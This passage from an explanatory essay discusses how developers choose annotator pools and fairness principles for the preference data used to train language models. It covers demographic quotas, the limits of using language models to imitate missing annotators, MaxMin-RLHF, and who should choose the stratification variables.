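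The amount of data the method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving a group's size roughly doubles the total number of annotators required. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that ignored groups. The guarantee covers only groups on the developer's list, and the model must be given each user's group.

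Larger pools help most when recruiters deliberately seek out people from rare groups. Finding 30 annotators for each of the 480 cells would take 14,400 people this way, compared with 200,000 if recruitment were random. The developer would then need very uneven weights to restore the population's proportions, which makes estimates for the country as a whole less precise. For most pools, it seems better to match the population on each main variable separately and add quotas for one or two combinations that evidence suggests matter, such as age with ideology.

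### Can a language model stand in for missing annotators?

Another way to fill an empty cell is to ask a language model to answer as the missing people would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 models on judgements of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Each model rated texts with and without a profile giving one or two of an annotator's characteristics, such as gender and race. The study then scored how closely the model's ratings matched those of real annotators in the same group, from 0 to 1 (a perfect match).

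Without a profile, the models generally matched White and college-educated annotators best. Profiles improved the match for nearly all base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. For instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use, profiles improved the match with White annotators and men but worsened it with Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. The largest drop in score for a single characteristic was 0.074, when models judged offensiveness as Black annotators. This is equivalent to moving about 30% of the predicted ratings one step further from the annotators' ratings on the five-point scale.

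The profiles seem to trigger stereotypes. With offensiveness rescaled to 0–1, women's ratings were only 0.003 above the average for all annotators, but the female profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.039. Black annotators' ratings were 0.052 above average, and their profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. This second comparison is less certain because the ratings come from POPQUORN, which has only a few dozen Black annotators. The published intervals for these effects reflect differences between models and don't include the uncertainty from sampling annotators.

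Longer profiles don't solve the problem. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the recorded characteristics on five tasks with five models. Agreement with real annotators usually peaked at one to three characteristics. On toxicity, giving a Mistral model the annotator's political affiliation and LGBTQ status raised agreement from 0.276 to 0.323, where 1 is perfect. Some of this gain may be luck, because the researchers picked the best of the 255 combinations that eight characteristics can form. On politeness, adding race lowered a Llama model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

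Developers can check how well a language model imitates annotators by comparing it with a baseline that always guesses the average rating. In the study by Xu, Derricks and colleagues, the best of four language models beat this baseline on offensiveness and chatbot safety, but all four did worse than the baseline on politeness and doctors' communication. The researchers also added imitated judgements to the training data of a model that predicts annotators' ratings, which helped most on the same two tasks, offensiveness and safety. The check requires real annotators, so it can't validate an imitation of people who are completely absent from the pool.

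Imitation may be more useful for deciding where to spend a limited budget for human judgements. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, used a language model to label most comparisons and obtained correct labels for the 20% where they expected the greatest benefit. In predicting preferences, the trained models made up 75 to 86% of the gap to models trained only on correct labels. The people and preferences were synthetic, so the result supports this way of dividing the budget but doesn't show that models can imitate real people. If the pool has no annotators from a group, recruiting some is still the safest remedy.

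### Should every group count in proportion?

A pool that mirrors the population follows one principle of fairness. Other principles can require different variables and produce a different model.

Suppose a user asks for a joke about a disability that 10% of the population has. Among people with the disability, 20% would rather the model tell the joke than decline. Among everyone else, 60% would. Under proportional representation, 56% of the votes favour telling it. If each vote from a person with the disability counted more than three times as much as anyone else's, most of the weighted vote would favour declining. Protecting the worst-off group also favours declining, because that satisfies at least 40% of each group, while telling the joke satisfies only 20% of people with the disability.

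Proportional representation counts everyone equally, and nobody has to decide who deserves extra influence. But a minority with distinctive preferences can lose every time. The people affected by an issue may recognise harms that outsiders miss, which is a reason to give them more weight. Coyne argues that, for evidence about harm, a wide range of annotators matters more than exact proportions. But it is hard to decide who is affected, because on issues like abortion or gun control almost everyone could claim to be.

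Deferring to experts makes sense for questions of fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, but experts have no special authority over whether a joke is worth telling.

| Principle | What the variables must record | Are population shares needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional representation | Characteristics related to joining and to judgements | Yes |
| Extra weight for people affected | Who bears the consequences | Yes, along with a decision about how much extra weight to give |
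| Deference to expertise | Relevant knowledge | No |
| Protecting the worst-off group | Which group each person belongs to | No |

### Who counts as the worst-off group?

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn the last principle into a training method. They train several reward models, assign each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, retrain each reward model on its own annotators, and repeat. The language model is then trained to maximise

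(lowest average score among the groups) − β × (distance from the starting model).

At each step, training raises the score of whichever group is doing worst. A group gets this priority regardless of its size, so developers don't need to know its population share.

The researchers tested the method on pairs of groups with different tastes, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. They first measured how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices:

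| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

The language model trained with the 10-to-1 pool gave answers that beat the original model's 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 58% and 60%. The test used only 50 requests, so chance could explain part of the difference, but two other pairs of groups showed a similar pattern.

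The developer had to set the number of groups in advance, and two was the right number because the researchers had created two groups. In a real population, the method could merge a small minority into a larger cluster. Grouping people by a recorded characteristic avoids that, but then the choice of variable determines whom the method protects.

Suppose four equally large groups rate two possible answers from 0 to 100:

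| Group | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, religious | 40 | 40 |
| Younger, not religious | 80 | 40 |
| Older, religious | 40 | 70 |
| Older, not religious | 80 | 70 |

If the developer groups people by age, the lowest group average is 60 for A and 40 for B, so the method chooses A. If the developer groups the same people, with the same ratings, by religion, the lowest group average is 40 for A and 55 for B, so the method chooses B.

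Protecting the group with the lowest score requires a common zero point for comparing groups, which choices between answers don't provide. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged. But that group might then no longer have the lowest score, and so lose its protection.

Giving every group the same amount of training data doesn't guarantee equal results. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), separate models trained on equal amounts of data matched their own groups better than before, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened on every characteristic.

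Developers can also combine principles. Ding and colleagues give extra priority both to a chosen group and to people whose preferences the training data represents poorly. With their main settings, being in the chosen group doubles a person's priority. A person whose data quality is 0.7 out of 1 gets about 2.5 times the priority of someone at 0.9, if a new label would improve both people's data equally. A poorly represented person outside the chosen group can therefore come before a well-represented member. Choosing these numbers involves a moral judgement about which claim is stronger, even though they look like technical settings.

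### Who should decide?

Coyne argues for leaving some choices to developers because the product is theirs and because keeping control makes it clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. These reasons are persuasive for matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. For politically controversial answers, Coyne favours binding input from the public, because reasonable people disagree and the answers affect them all.

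Public input works only if the company respects it throughout the rest of the process. Coyne warns that a company that screens its annotators for agreement with its own staff may appear to share responsibility with the public while keeping most of the control.

Asking the public to choose the variables also raises the original problem again, because someone must choose whom to ask. Inviting people at random, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, reduces the developer's influence, although those who accept may still be unrepresentative. It may help to have the public decide which principle applies and which groups need protection, and have statisticians work out which variables meet the four tests.

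Regulators answer to governments rather than to a company's customers, and they could apply the same rules to every developer. But a government with the power to choose the variables could leave out a religious or political minority it dislikes. It would be safer for regulators to make developers publish their target population, their stratification variables and each group's share of the final weight. Outsiders could then see whose judgements the model learned from and challenge the choice.
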